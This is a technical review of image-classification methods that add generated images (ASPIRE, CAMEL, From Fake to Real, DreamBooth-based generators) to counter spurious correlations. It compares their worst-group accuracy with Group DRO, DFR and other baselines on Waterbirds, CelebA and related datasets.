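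The nine methods include Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that this network classifies poorly. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) identifies likely minority images as JTT does, then trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly. DivDis trains several classifiers to make different predictions and picks the most reliable one. MaskTune hides the parts of each image that the network relied on most, then trains the network again.

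The table gives WGA without and with the ASPIRE images.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4 → 78.7 | 43.4 → 50.5 | 42.3 → 51.6 | 12.6 → 50.1 |
| DivDis | 85.6 → 87.2 | 55.0 → 57.4 | 39.3 → 43.6 | 15.5 → 35.5 |
| MaskTune | 78.0 → 81.6 | 77.9 → 81.2 | 31.6 → 37.5 | 33.0 → 41.0 |
| LfF | 78.0 → 83.2 | 77.2 → 81.7 | 70.2 → 75.4 | 58.8 → 63.8 |
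| JTT | 86.7 → 90.2 | 81.1 → 85.7 | 73.0 → 75.5 | 63.5 → 65.2 |
| CnC | 88.7 → 90.8 | 88.1 → 89.9 | 73.7 → 76.8 | 60.5 → 65.9 |
| Group subsampling | 88.9 → 90.7 | 86.2 → 88.6 | 74.2 → 77.5 | 62.3 → 66.7 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 → 92.8 | 88.9 → 90.1 | 75.4 → 78.7 | 65.6 → 67.4 |
| DFR | 81.7 → 85.3 | 80.5 → 85.5 | 78.8 → 84.2 | 33.3 → 37.5 |

ERM trained with the generated images still had lower worst-group accuracy than Group DRO trained without them, by 12.7 points on Waterbirds, 38.4 on CelebA, 23.8 on SpuCo Dogs and 15.5 on Hard ImageNet. Tuning alone can raise ERM's worst-group accuracy more than these images did. When Idrissi and colleagues chose ERM's settings using group-labeled validation images, ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA without any generated images.

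The number of added images helps to explain the gap. On the three datasets with minority images, Ghosh and colleagues doubled the number of minority images by adding generated ones. For Waterbirds, this meant adding 240 images, which lowered the bias ratio only from 95% to about 90%. The background therefore still predicts the class well, and training with ERM still strongly favors using it. On CelebA, the share of blond men rose from 0.9% to 1.7%. Group DRO and balanced sampling correct the imbalance much more strongly.

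Choosing the number of images this way also requires group labels, although generating the images does not. Ghosh and colleagues note that one could instead find the number by searching over settings, and they report no sign of overfitting with up to three times as many images.

The most striking result is on Hard ImageNet, where ASPIRE added as many generated images as there were training images and ERM's WGA rose 37.5 points, from 12.6% to 50.1%. The training data has no minority images, so generation can supply them where reweighting cannot. However, the ERM score is hard to interpret because group subsampling reached 62.3% without generated images. With no minority images, subsampling can balance little more than the classes, and it is unclear why that alone would raise WGA so far above ERM's 12.6%. The ERM network may have been poorly tuned, or the methods may have used some other grouping.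 The generated images added only 1.8 points to Group DRO and 4.4 to group subsampling.

### Are the small gains real?

Group DRO's 1.2-point gain on CelebA is about two more correct classifications among the 180 test photographs of blond men. Its 1.4-point gain on Waterbirds is nine more among the 642 test images of waterbirds on land. Without image-by-image results, sampling error could plausibly explain a difference of less than about 6.3 points on CelebA, or 3 points on Waterbirds, between two runs at these accuracies.

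When the same calculation is repeated at each method's own accuracy, few gains on these two datasets are clearly larger than sampling error. On Waterbirds, LfF's gain of 5.2 points exceeds the threshold and JTT's 3.5 points are right at it. None of the nine gains on CelebA exceeds it, not even ERM's 7.1 points, because sampling error is largest for accuracies near 50%. The gains on the other two datasets are easier to tell from chance. Sampling error couldn't explain ERM's gain of 9.3 points on SpuCo Dogs even if the worst group had only 500 test images.

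All 36 differences are positive, which is some evidence for ASPIRE. But they are not 36 independent tests, because all nine methods were tested on the same images and trained with images from the same generation process. If the generated birds resemble the test birds in some irrelevant way, every method could benefit.

Some of the baselines also seem to come from earlier papers. The scores for Group DRO, JTT and LfF on Waterbirds and CelebA match previously published ones to the decimal, in both worst-group and average accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues give standard deviations for the runs with ASPIRE images but not for these baselines. If they copied the baselines, the gains over them include any differences in tuning or software between the new runs and the earlier ones. Those differences could easily exceed 1.4 points, since Group DRO's rerun scores on Waterbirds range from 79% to 87%.

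MaskTune's baseline scores on Waterbirds look like a copying error, because they are identical to LfF's, at 78.0% for the worst group and 91.2% on average. Luo and colleagues list MaskTune at 86.4%, higher than the 81.6% it reached with ASPIRE images.

It is also unclear whether ASPIRE's worst-group accuracy is comparable with that of published baselines, which report the lowest accuracy among four separate groups. Ghosh and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as the accuracy on minority images, and their dataset table combines the two minority groups of Waterbirds into one with 2,897 test images. If they also combined the groups when scoring, the result would be an average at least as high as the accuracy of the worse group, and the comparison would favor ASPIRE.

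### Images that ignore the spurious attribute

Adding any new images might help, whether or not they break the spurious correlation. To check this, Ghosh and colleagues repeated every experiment with two other methods of generating training images, neither of which targets minority groups. Azizi and colleagues designed one in 2023 to improve ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues designed the other in 2021 to make networks harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image.

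The table gives the average change in WGA over the nine methods, in percentage points.

| Images added | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizi recipe | −3.0 | −3.1 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Gowal recipe | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| ASPIRE | +3.0 | +3.6 | +4.7 | +9.8 |

The Azizi images lowered WGA in all 36 comparisons. Group DRO's WGA fell from 91.4% to 88.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.9% to 85.6% on CelebA, and ERM's fell from 43.4% to 36.2% on CelebA. Average accuracy usually rose, so on that measure alone the images would have seemed to help. Ghosh and colleagues attribute these results to the generator's tendency to reproduce the images it was conditioned on. If most of those images show waterbirds on water, most of the new ones will too, and the minority becomes an even smaller share of the training set.

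This explanation does not cover the Gowal images, which do not target any shortcut but still raised WGA in 35 of the 36 comparisons. In the other, Group DRO on Hard ImageNet, WGA fell by 0.1 points. The average gain from the Gowal images was between a third and a half of ASPIRE's. Part of ASPIRE's benefit may therefore come from something other than removing spurious features, such as the regularizing effect of more varied training data.

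For methods that already balance the groups, ASPIRE and Gowal images give especially close results on CelebA. Group DRO scored 90.1% with ASPIRE images and 89.8% with Gowal images, and group subsampling scored 88.6% and 88.2%. Both differences are smaller than the change from classifying one more test photograph correctly. On Waterbirds, ASPIRE's advantage is 1.2 points for Group DRO and 1.0 for group subsampling. Its advantage is larger for ERM, at 3.0 points on Waterbirds and 4.8 on CelebA, which makes sense if targeted images help mainly by making the training set less skewed.

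### The low scores for DFR

ASPIRE reports baseline DFR scores of 81.7% on Waterbirds and 80.5% on CelebA, well below the 92.9% and 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues published. One reason, given in the appendix, is that Ghosh and colleagues refitted the last layer on a small balanced set of training images, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues used validation images.

That explains the CelebA result, where Kirichenko and colleagues measured 80.7% when they refitted on training images. It doesn't explain why they measured 90.2% on Waterbirds, 8.5 points above ASPIRE's baseline. A weaker starting network probably isn't the cause, since the two papers report almost the same ERM scores on Waterbirds (74.4% and 74.9%).

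The balancing may have differed. Ghosh and colleagues describe a set with equal numbers of majority and minority images, rather than equal numbers from all four groups. On Waterbirds, about 77% of the images in such a set would be landbirds, which could bias the new layer against waterbirds. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that the balancing method affects how well DFR works on at least one network, Swin-Tiny. However, the published ASPIRE code has an option that tunes the class weights, which could offset the imbalance.

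The generated images may also have improved DFR for a reason other than their content. Ghosh and colleagues added them only in DFR's second stage, when they refitted the last layer. Ghosh's code repository also lists two training steps, the first using only the training set and the second a "holdout + augmented set". Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting works better on images that the rest of the network was not trained on. This is true of the generated images, so they could help even if they contained nothing that the real minority images lack.

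Adding ASPIRE images did not bring DFR up to its usual level. It scored 85.3% on Waterbirds and 85.5% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 89.9% and 89.0% with only real training images, by saving the minority images for retraining the last layer.

### The missing comparison with real images

Adding generated minority images makes the minority groups larger and introduces birds, backgrounds or faces that were not in the training data. Duplicating each of the 240 minority images in Waterbirds would give the same group sizes as adding 240 generated ones, so only the second change requires a generator. Ghosh and colleagues report no run with duplicated images, nor one with an equal number of additional real images, so the ERM results cannot separate the two effects.

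Oversampling gives a rough idea of how much repeating existing images can help. Sagawa and colleagues used it to reach worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 78.7% and 50.5% for ERM with ASPIRE images. Oversampling repeats the rare images far more than once, so these results don't show what adding only as many duplicates as ASPIRE adds images would achieve. They do show that giving existing images more weight is enough to produce gains several times as large as ERM's gains from ASPIRE.

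Methods that already equalize the groups seem to offer a cleaner test, because their gains should come mainly from new content, but adding generated images can also let group subsampling use more real ones. If 56 generated images double the number of waterbirds on land, the method can keep 112 images from every group instead of 56. The balanced training set then grows from 224 to 448 images, and about half of the additional images are real ones that would otherwise have been discarded. These real images could account for part of the method's 1.8-point gain on Waterbirds.

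Real and generated images could have been compared directly on Waterbirds, whose validation set contains 599 real minority images. Adding 240 of them to the training set, in the same proportions as the generated ones, would show how much accuracy is lost by using generated images instead of real ones. The remaining validation images could still be used to choose the settings. CelebA's validation set is too small for the same comparison, since it has only 182 blond men and ASPIRE added 1,387 images.

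## Pretraining on balanced synthetic images: From Fake to Real

ASPIRE puts generated and real images in the same training set. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) argue that this creates a new shortcut, because a network may learn to treat the two kinds of image differently. Their method, From Fake to Real (FFR), trains on balanced generated images first and then on real images. On average over three datasets and several bias ratios, it raised the worst-group accuracy of both Group DRO and group oversampling by 13 points, far more than ASPIRE did. However, most of these tests used training sets more imbalanced than Waterbirds, so methods that reuse real minority images had few available.

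### Early comparisons with GANs

Researchers were comparing generated images with Group DRO before text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion existed. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, based their method, CAMEL, on CycleGAN, a type of GAN that learns to translate images from one set into another. CAMEL has two stages:

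1. For each class, train a CycleGAN to translate between the groups, for example to turn a waterbird on water into a waterbird on land.
2. Train a classifier on the original and translated images. Its loss is the worst group's loss within each class, averaged over the classes, plus a consistency penalty that grows when the classifier's predictions differ between versions of the same image.

The table gives WGA on three datasets. For CelebA, Goel and colleagues cut the number of images of women without blond hair from 71,629 to 4,054, so that hair color and gender are correlated in both classes. The third dataset, ISIC, contains images of skin lesions, and colored bandages appear only in those of benign lesions.

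| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA, undersampled | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.7 | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| ERM with GAN images added | 76.9 | 65.9 | – |
| Group DRO | 83.8 | 82.2 | 65.0 |
| CAMEL | 89.1 | 83.9 | 77.5 |

Adding GAN images to ordinary training raised WGA on Waterbirds by 4.2 points, almost the same as ASPIRE's gain of 4.3, but WGA remained well below Group DRO's. CAMEL beat Group DRO on all three datasets. Its 1.7-point lead on CelebA corresponds to only about three photographs of blond men, but its leads on Waterbirds and ISIC are larger than sampling error would explain. Group DRO's 83.8% on Waterbirds is below its published 91.4%, partly because Goel and colleagues did not crop the images, and the extra background makes the task harder.

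The CycleGAN images may have contributed little to CAMEL's lead on Waterbirds. When Goel and colleagues replaced them with standard edits such as rotations, flips and color changes, but kept the consistency penalty, WGA was 88.5%, compared with 89.1% for CAMEL in the same experiment. Using both kinds of image gave 90.6%. The CycleGAN images did reduce the largest accuracy gap between groups in the same class, from 6.5 points to 3.1.

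Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, used a single GAN for many CelebA tasks. A GAN turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image. They fitted two linear classifiers to these vectors, one for the target attribute, such as wearing a hat, and one for gender. If w_t and w_g are the classifiers' weight vectors, each of length 1, b_g is the gender classifier's offset and ρ = w_t·w_g, then each z has a partner

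z′ = z − 2 (w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − ρ²) × (w_g − ρ w_t).

The partner has the same target score as z and the opposite gender score, so the two images should match in whether the person wears a hat but differ in gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 such pairs to the 162,770 real training images.

They did not report WGA. Their main fairness measure was the difference between men and women in the false negative rate, the share of people with an attribute whom the classifier misses. For attributes whose labels did not depend on the person's gender, the pairs reduced this difference from 16.7 to 13.9 points. Average precision, which summarizes performance over all decision thresholds, fell slightly, from 83.9 to 83.0. Adding GAN images without their partners made the difference larger than it was with real images alone. The GAN reproduced the correlations in CelebA, much as the untargeted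 Azizi images did in ASPIRE's experiments.

Reweighting the real images was more effective on this measure, leaving a difference of 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the GAN pairs over a wider set of attributes. However, its average precision was 1.9 points lower, and it tended to reverse the bias. The pairs did worst on highly skewed attributes, where they left a difference of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that trains separate classifiers for men and women.

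### How mixing creates a new shortcut

Qraitem and colleagues distinguish two ways of mixing generated and real images. *Uniform synthetic balancing* generates enough images to bring every group up to the size of the largest. *Additive synthetic balancing* adds an equal number of generated images to every group, as Ramaswamy and colleagues aimed to do. In both cases, the network may learn to recognize generated images by small flaws or statistical traces the generator leaves. It can then predict the class from the background combined with whether the image is real.

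The Waterbirds training set provides an example. Uniform balancing would bring every group up to 3,498 images by adding 9,197 generated ones. Half of the birds on each background would then be landbirds, so the background alone would no longer predict the class. The counts look different when real and generated images are separated:

| Background and source | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Larger class |
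|---|---|---|---|
| Land, real | 3,498 | 56 | landbirds, 98% |
| Water, real | 184 | 1,057 | waterbirds, 85% |
| Land, generated | 0 | 3,442 | waterbirds, 100% |
| Water, generated | 3,314 | 2,441 | landbirds, 58% |

A network that used only the background and whether the image was real or generated could classify 81% of these images correctly. It would label a real bird on water a waterbird and a generated bird on water a landbird. Since all the test images are real, it would get every waterbird on land wrong, like a network that relied on the background in the original data.

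Additive balancing would spread the same 9,197 images evenly, about 2,299 per group. Background and class would then be uncorrelated among the generated images, but the background would still match the class in 95% of the real images and about 65% of the whole training set.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that some shortcut of this kind always remains. Let Y be the class, B the spurious attribute and G the source of an image, real or generated. If Y depends on B in the real data, then adding generated images can never produce a training set in which

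P(Y | B, G) = P(Y)

for every combination of B and G.

Adding generated images does not change the real ones, so P(Y | B, real) stays the same. If the equation held, P(Y | B, real) would be the same for every value of B. The class would then not depend on the attribute in the real data, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

In the paper's original version, the theorem by Qraitem and colleagues covers any dataset in which the class depends on the attribute. The current version also requires one attribute value to be more common in one class and another value in a different class. CelebA's hair-color task does not meet this condition, because women outnumber men among both blond and non-blond people. The short argument above does not need the condition, so it also applies to CelebA.

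The theorem has limited practical use because it does not establish how strong the remaining shortcut is or whether a network will use it, and it covers only adding images. Discarding or reweighting real images can remove the correlation completely. Group DRO and oversampling can also do this on a mixed training set if they treat real and generated images as separate groups, but that doubles the number of groups. On Waterbirds, they would have to balance eight groups instead of four, and there would still be only 56 real images of waterbirds on land.

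### How FFR works and how its developers tested it

FFR keeps the two kinds of image apart:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group and train a network on them with ERM.
2. Fine-tune the network on the real images, using either ERM or a method that corrects for imbalance.

The network trains on generated and real images in separate steps, so telling them apart cannot help it. The real images are still imbalanced, however, and Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network may relearn the original shortcut in the second step. They therefore also tested FFR with Group DRO and oversampling in that step, and with DFR.

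From Fake to Real used three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the task is to recognize smiling and the spurious attribute is gender. In UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the task is to recognize gender and the spurious attribute is age. SpuCo Animals has four classes (small dogs, big dogs, landbirds and waterbirds), with backgrounds as the spurious attribute. Stable Diffusion generated the synthetic images from prompts that named the attribute and the class.

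Qraitem and colleagues removed minority images to set the bias ratio to 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9%. SpuCo Animals already starts at 95%, which left 14 combinations of dataset and ratio. On each, they trained ResNet-50 networks with no generated images, uniform balancing, additive balancing or FFR, and combined each option with ERM, oversampling, Group DRO and DFR. The three options that used generated images all used the same number.

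### Results averaged over all bias ratios

With ERM, average worst-group accuracy was 52.6% for additive balancing and 70.3% for FFR. Correcting for imbalance after mixing raised additive balancing to 69.0%, closing most of the gap. Replacing ERM with Group DRO or oversampling in FFR's second step raised its worst-group accuracy by about 3 points.

Compared with training on real images alone, FFR raised the accuracy of Group DRO and oversampling by 13 points each, and that of DFR by 4. Group DRO and oversampling must therefore have averaged about 60% without generated images, 10 points less than FFR with plain ERM. In ASPIRE's experiments, by contrast, Group DRO on real images was much more accurate than ERM with generated ones.

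The available averages for individual datasets, all with ERM, show how much the overall figure conceals:

| Training images | CelebA-HQ | SpuCo Animals | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.9 | 30.6 | – |
| Uniform balancing | – | 59.5 | 36.5 |
| Additive balancing | – | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| FFR | 82.3 | 72.6 | 56.2 |

FFR's lead on UTKFace is less certain than the averages suggest, because the standard deviations for the two mixing methods were 10 to 12 points. On CelebA-HQ, FFR also had the highest WGA with a vision transformer, a different type of image network, so its advantage does not seem specific to ResNet-50. WGA with the vision transformer was 54.2% with real images only, 64.9% with uniform balancing, 60.1% with additive balancing and 82.8% with FFR.

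These averages depend strongly on which bias ratios are included. In a class with 5,000 majority images, a ratio of 95% leaves about 263 minority images, 99% leaves 51 and 99.9% leaves 5. A network cannot learn much about a group from five photographs, even when they are reweighted, so generated images have the greatest advantage at the highest ratios. Nine of the 14 combinations have a ratio of 97% or more. If FFR raised Group DRO's accuracy by 20 points in those nine and did not change it in the other five, the average gain would still be about 13 points.

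For the milder ratios, Qraitem and colleagues plot separate results only with ERM. In these results, FFR matched or beat both ways of mixing on every dataset and at every ratio, leading by more than 10 points on UTKFace at 95%. As the imbalance grew, the mixing methods lost accuracy on the two face datasets, while FFR remained stable. For Group DRO, oversampling and DFR, the paper reports only averages over all the ratios, and its supplement lists the learning rates at each ratio but not the scores. The 13-point gain therefore doesn't estimate how much FFR would add to Group DRO on Waterbirds at the 95% ratio. Later researchers' reruns of FFR, at ordinary and extreme imbalance, are a better guide.

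### Were the baselines tuned well enough?

Qraitem and colleagues ran more than 5,000 experiments but mainly tuned the learning rate. On the face datasets, they fixed weight decay, which works much like an ℓ2 penalty, at 0.00001, far below the 0.1 that Sagawa and colleagues used for Group DRO on CelebA. FFR could add less to a more thoroughly tuned baseline, although very low learning rates may have kept Group DRO from memorizing the training images here.

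The learning rates may also have given FFR an unfair advantage. The stated search went down to 10⁻⁷, and several baselines ended up at that limit, so they might have improved with smaller values. The rates listed for FFR include 10⁻⁸, which is below the stated range. Fine-tuning at such a low rate barely changes the network's weights, which may be part of the reason FFR avoids relearning the shortcut from the biased real images.

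The choice of learning rate was also noisy, because Qraitem and colleagues guaranteed only ten validation images per group. If a network is right on 70% of a group, its measured accuracy on ten images has a standard error of 14.5 points. Such small groups would be a particular problem for DFR, which normally has 133 validation images from each group on Waterbirds.

### Does the new shortcut explain FFR's advantage?

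Qraitem and colleagues tested the networks on generated images as well as real ones, to check whether the networks had learned a shortcut from mixing. On SpuCo Animals, WGA on generated images was 68.7% for uniform balancing, 80.7% for additive balancing and 89.2% for FFR. The background predicts the class of generated training images only under uniform balancing, so that method's low score fits the theory. Projections of the networks' features also separated real from generated images more clearly after mixing than after FFR. This suggests that the networks could distinguish the two, but not that they used the difference to predict the class.

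The improvement of additive balancing from 52.6% to 69.0% does not by itself show that the network exploits the difference between real and generated images, because methods such as Group DRO would correct for the imbalance in the real images even if the network could not recognize a generated one. A more direct test would add real minority images instead of generated ones and again compare mixing with separate training. All the images would then be real, so any remaining advantage of separate training would need another explanation.

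The order of the two steps matters. On SpuCo Animals, FFR's order, with generated images first and real ones second, gave a WGA of 72.6%, while the reverse order gave 59.6%. WGA averaged 51.2% after training only on generated images and 30.6% after training only on real ones. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that finishing on generated images makes the network overfit to them. *AIM-Fair* (2025) also finishes on generated images, but fine-tunes only selected parts of the biased network.

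### Balance or simply more pretraining?

FFR's extra round of training on images of the right classes might help even if the groups were not balanced. Qraitem and colleagues tested this on CelebA-HQ by giving the generated images the same imbalance as the real ones. The table shows average WGA over the five bias ratios and includes a version whose prompts did not mention gender.

| Generated images used for pretraining | WGA |
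|---|---|
| None | 58.9 |
| Same imbalance as the real images | 69.6 |
| Prompts that do not mention gender | 77.6 |
| Balanced by gender and smiling | 82.3 |

Pretraining on imbalanced synthetic images accounts for 10.7 of FFR's 23.4-point gain over ordinary training, and balancing the images adds the other 12.7. Nearly half of the gain therefore doesn't depend on balancing. That part could come from the greater variety of faces or from the additional training on the task.

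FFR kept 18.7 points of its gain when the prompts omitted gender. This is relevant to group-label access because nobody specified the spurious attribute to the generator. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion. A generator with biases closer to those of the training set would probably do worse, as the imbalanced version did.

Image quality also affected FFR's accuracy. On UTKFace, Qraitem and colleagues degraded the generated images with heavy pixelation, blur and noise. FFR's WGA fell from 56.2% to 50.6%, still above the 40.2% that additive balancing reached with undamaged images.

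These CelebA-HQ results all used ERM in the second step, so balanced pretraining was the only correction for the imbalance. Group DRO and oversampling also correct the imbalance, so with them, balance in the generated images could matter less and additional training could account for more of the gain. Separating the two effects would require running Group DRO after both balanced and imbalanced pretraining at each bias ratio.

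## Generators fine-tuned on each group, at ordinary and extreme imbalance

FFR uses Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning, and its images often look unlike the real training images. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned the generator on the real images of each group. On the standard datasets, their best classifiers scored 2 to 6 points below Group DRO. When they skewed the training sets so that 99.9% of the images followed the majority pattern, their main method beat Group DRO by 30 to 61 points. That lead is too large to be due to chance, but Group DRO also scored below ordinary training in these tests, which raises doubts about how it was set up.

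### Four ways to generate a group's images

Basu and colleagues compared four generators, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

- Plain Stable Diffusion receives only a prompt, such as "photo of a waterbird on land".
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a separate copy of the generator for each group by training a small set of added weights. Each copy trains on as many images as the smallest group contains, which is 56 for Waterbirds and 1,387 for CelebA.
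- DreamBooth also fine-tunes one copy per group, but ties the group's appearance to a new word in the prompt. Its inventors designed it to learn a single subject, such as one particular dog, from three to five photographs. Basu and colleagues used 100 images per group, although Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land.
- Clustered DreamBooth divides each group into clusters of similar images and trains one DreamBooth model per cluster, so that no single model has to represent a whole group. The number of clusters is about one-twentieth of the smallest group's size, up to a limit of 20.

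Clustering makes the method expensive. With three clusters in each of four groups, Waterbirds needs 12 fine-tuned generators, and CelebA needs 80.

Fine-tuning addresses two weaknesses of plain Stable Diffusion. More than half of a sample of its "waterbird on land" images contained water, even though the prompt explicitly excluded it. Its images also differ in style from the dataset's, looking more natural than the collages in Waterbirds. Basu and colleagues measured this mismatch on CelebA with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. For blond men, the distance was 92.5 with plain Stable Diffusion, 58.5 with DreamBooth and 46.9 with Clustered DreamBooth.

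### From generated images to a classifier

The rest of the procedure is the same for all four generators:

1. Generate 5,000 images for each group.
2. Score every image with CLIP, a model that measures how well images match texts or other images, and keep the top 75% in each group.
3. Train a ResNet-50 on these balanced images. Its loss combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together.
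4. Freeze the features and refit the last layer on all the real training images, drawing equally from each class.

The score in step 2 is

α × (match with "photo of a [class]") + (1 − α) × (similarity to the group's average real image),

where α is 0.5 on the standard datasets and the average is taken over CLIP's numerical representations of the images. With Clustered DreamBooth, choosing images by this score gave a WGA about 3 points higher than choosing them at random on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, however, keeping every generated image worked just as well as keeping the top 75% (88.1% in both cases), so the filter's benefit there is doubtful.

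Unlike DFR, step 4 uses neither validation images nor balanced groups, so the correction has to come from the features learned in step 3. After training only on Clustered DreamBooth images, the classifier had a WGA of 87.4% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, and refitting on real images added less than a point to each. However, the generators had learned from the real images, and they needed group labels on the training set, as Group DRO does.

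### Results at both levels of imbalance

The table gives WGA on each standard dataset and on its 99.9% version. UTKFace has a standard ratio of 90%.

| Training | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| SELF | 93.0 | 25.5 | 83.9 | 45.6 | 65.9 | 0.6 |
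| FFR, rerun | 69.5 | 57.3 | 68.9 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 55.0 |
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 | 61.5 | 82.3 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

On the standard datasets, Group DRO beat the best generator by 2.1 points on Waterbirds, 4.8 on CelebA and 5.6 on UTKFace. Sampling error could account for the first two gaps. Clustered DreamBooth's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are also almost the same as the 88.0% and 83.3% that Sagawa and colleagues reached by oversampling real images, which requires no generator.

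The baselines had the advantage of tuning. Group DRO's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA match to the decimal the ones Sagawa and colleagues published, which came from a search over settings. Basu and colleagues used the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size for all their own classifiers. DreamBooth would be ahead on Waterbirds if Group DRO's rerun scores (79% to 87%) replaced the published one. On CelebA, Group DRO's lowest rerun score, 86.9%, is still above Clustered DreamBooth's 84.1%.

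DreamBooth's 89.3% on Waterbirds may be slightly too high. In a separate test of how many images are needed, DreamBooth scored 89.3% with 5,000 generated images in total and 88.3% with 20,000, the number in the stated procedure. More images did not reliably help either DreamBooth or Clustered DreamBooth.

One of the additional experiments tests more directly whether generated images improve an existing method. After training on Clustered DreamBooth images, Basu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on real images, cutting every group to the size of the smallest. This is, in effect, group subsampling with synthetic pretraining. WGA on CelebA was 88.8%, compared with 85.6% for Idrissi and colleagues' subsampling without generated images. On Waterbirds it was 87.7%, compared with 89.1%. Pretraining may have helped on CelebA, but the difference is within sampling error, and there is no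 sign of a benefit on Waterbirds.

### What remains at a 99.9% bias ratio

If a class has M majority images, a bias ratio of r leaves M(1 − r)/r minority images. In Waterbirds, keeping all the majority images would leave

1,057 × 0.001/0.999 ≈ 1.1 waterbirds on land, and 3,498 × 0.001/0.999 ≈ 3.5 landbirds on water.

The training set therefore has about one waterbird on land and four landbirds on water, down from 56 and 184.

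In the 99.9% version of CelebA, Basu and colleagues treat women without blond hair as a minority group, as well as blond men. By the same formula, about 23 blond men and 67 women without blond hair would remain. Women without blond hair are the largest group in the standard training set, and the network can learn from them that being a woman does not imply being blond. The 99.9% version removes nearly all of this evidence, which makes it a different and harder task.

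Reweighting cannot make up for missing variety. If a group has only one image, a network can reduce the group's loss to zero by memorizing any detail of the bird or the trees behind it. Oversampling would repeat that image about 3,500 times to match the largest group, and subsampling would cut every group to one image, leaving four in total. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorization to a small share of a network's neurons, which strongly affect accuracy on minority training images but have little effect on majority ones. Because of this memorization, the network does well on the minority images it trained on and poorly on new ones.

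### Making rare groups from common ones

A generator cannot learn what waterbirds on land look like from one example, so for the 99.9% versions Basu and colleagues used generators fine-tuned on a majority group and changed the prompt. The model trained on waterbirds on water produced waterbirds on land, and the model trained on blond women produced blond men. The prompts put extra emphasis on the desired attribute and listed its opposite as something to exclude. With the DreamBooth models, leaving the learned word out of the prompt gave images that matched it better.

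These images combine the style of the dataset with what Stable Diffusion learned from other images about forests or men's faces, which reweighting can't draw on. Clustered DreamBooth worked well, losing only 3.9 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 2.3 on CelebA between the standard and 99.9% versions. LoRA was less reliable, losing 25 points on Waterbirds.

The filter is weaker in this setting. Basu and colleagues had almost no real minority images to average, so they set α to 1, which makes the score depend only on the match with the class name. A waterbird that the generator mistakenly placed on water can still pass the filter because it matches "photo of a waterbird". Its class label is correct, so the main harm is that the supposedly balanced set contains too many majority images.

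### Why Group DRO scored below ordinary training

With 99.9% of the images in the majority groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 5.5 points below ERM's on Waterbirds, 4.5 on CelebA and 0.5 on UTKFace. Only the Waterbirds gap is larger than sampling error would explain. Still, Group DRO uses group labels to protect the worst group, so it should not do worse than ERM, which ignores them.

Tuning is one possible cause. Basu and colleagues used existing code for Group DRO but do not state its ℓ2 penalty, stopping point or adjustment for group size in the 99.9% runs. Settings carried over from the standard dataset could seriously harm training. With the constant that worked best on standard Waterbirds, C = 2, the adjustment C/√n_g would add 2 to the loss of a group with one image, but only 0.06 to the loss of waterbirds on water. Group DRO would then treat the common group as the worst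 only if its loss exceeded about 1.94. Random guessing between two classes gives a loss of 0.69, so training could concentrate on the single rare image and largely neglect the common ones. It is unknown whether this happened, but the example shows why Group DRO needs retuning at each bias ratio.

ERM's score also looks low. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, and it reached a WGA of 38.4%. That is 9.4 points above ERM and 14.9 above Group DRO in Basu and colleagues' experiment, which kept a few minority images. Better tuning might therefore narrow the gap, but a baseline at 38.4% would still be 46 points behind Clustered DreamBooth.

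The validation images could matter much more. SELF refits the last layer on held-out images. Its 93.0% on standard Waterbirds matches the score LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar obtained with half the validation set in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). That set already has balanced backgrounds, so they could reach 92.6% by balancing only the classes when refitting on it, without using group labels to train.

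A more skewed training set should not undo this as long as the network still learns to recognize the birds, as Kirichenko and colleagues' network did. They conclude that features learned without minority images are good enough for state-of-the-art results once the last layer is refitted. SELF's fall to 25.5% would therefore be surprising if it still used the standard validation images. Basu and colleagues do not explain which images SELF used. They may have skewed the validation set too, or taken the held-out images from the training set. They did not test DFR.

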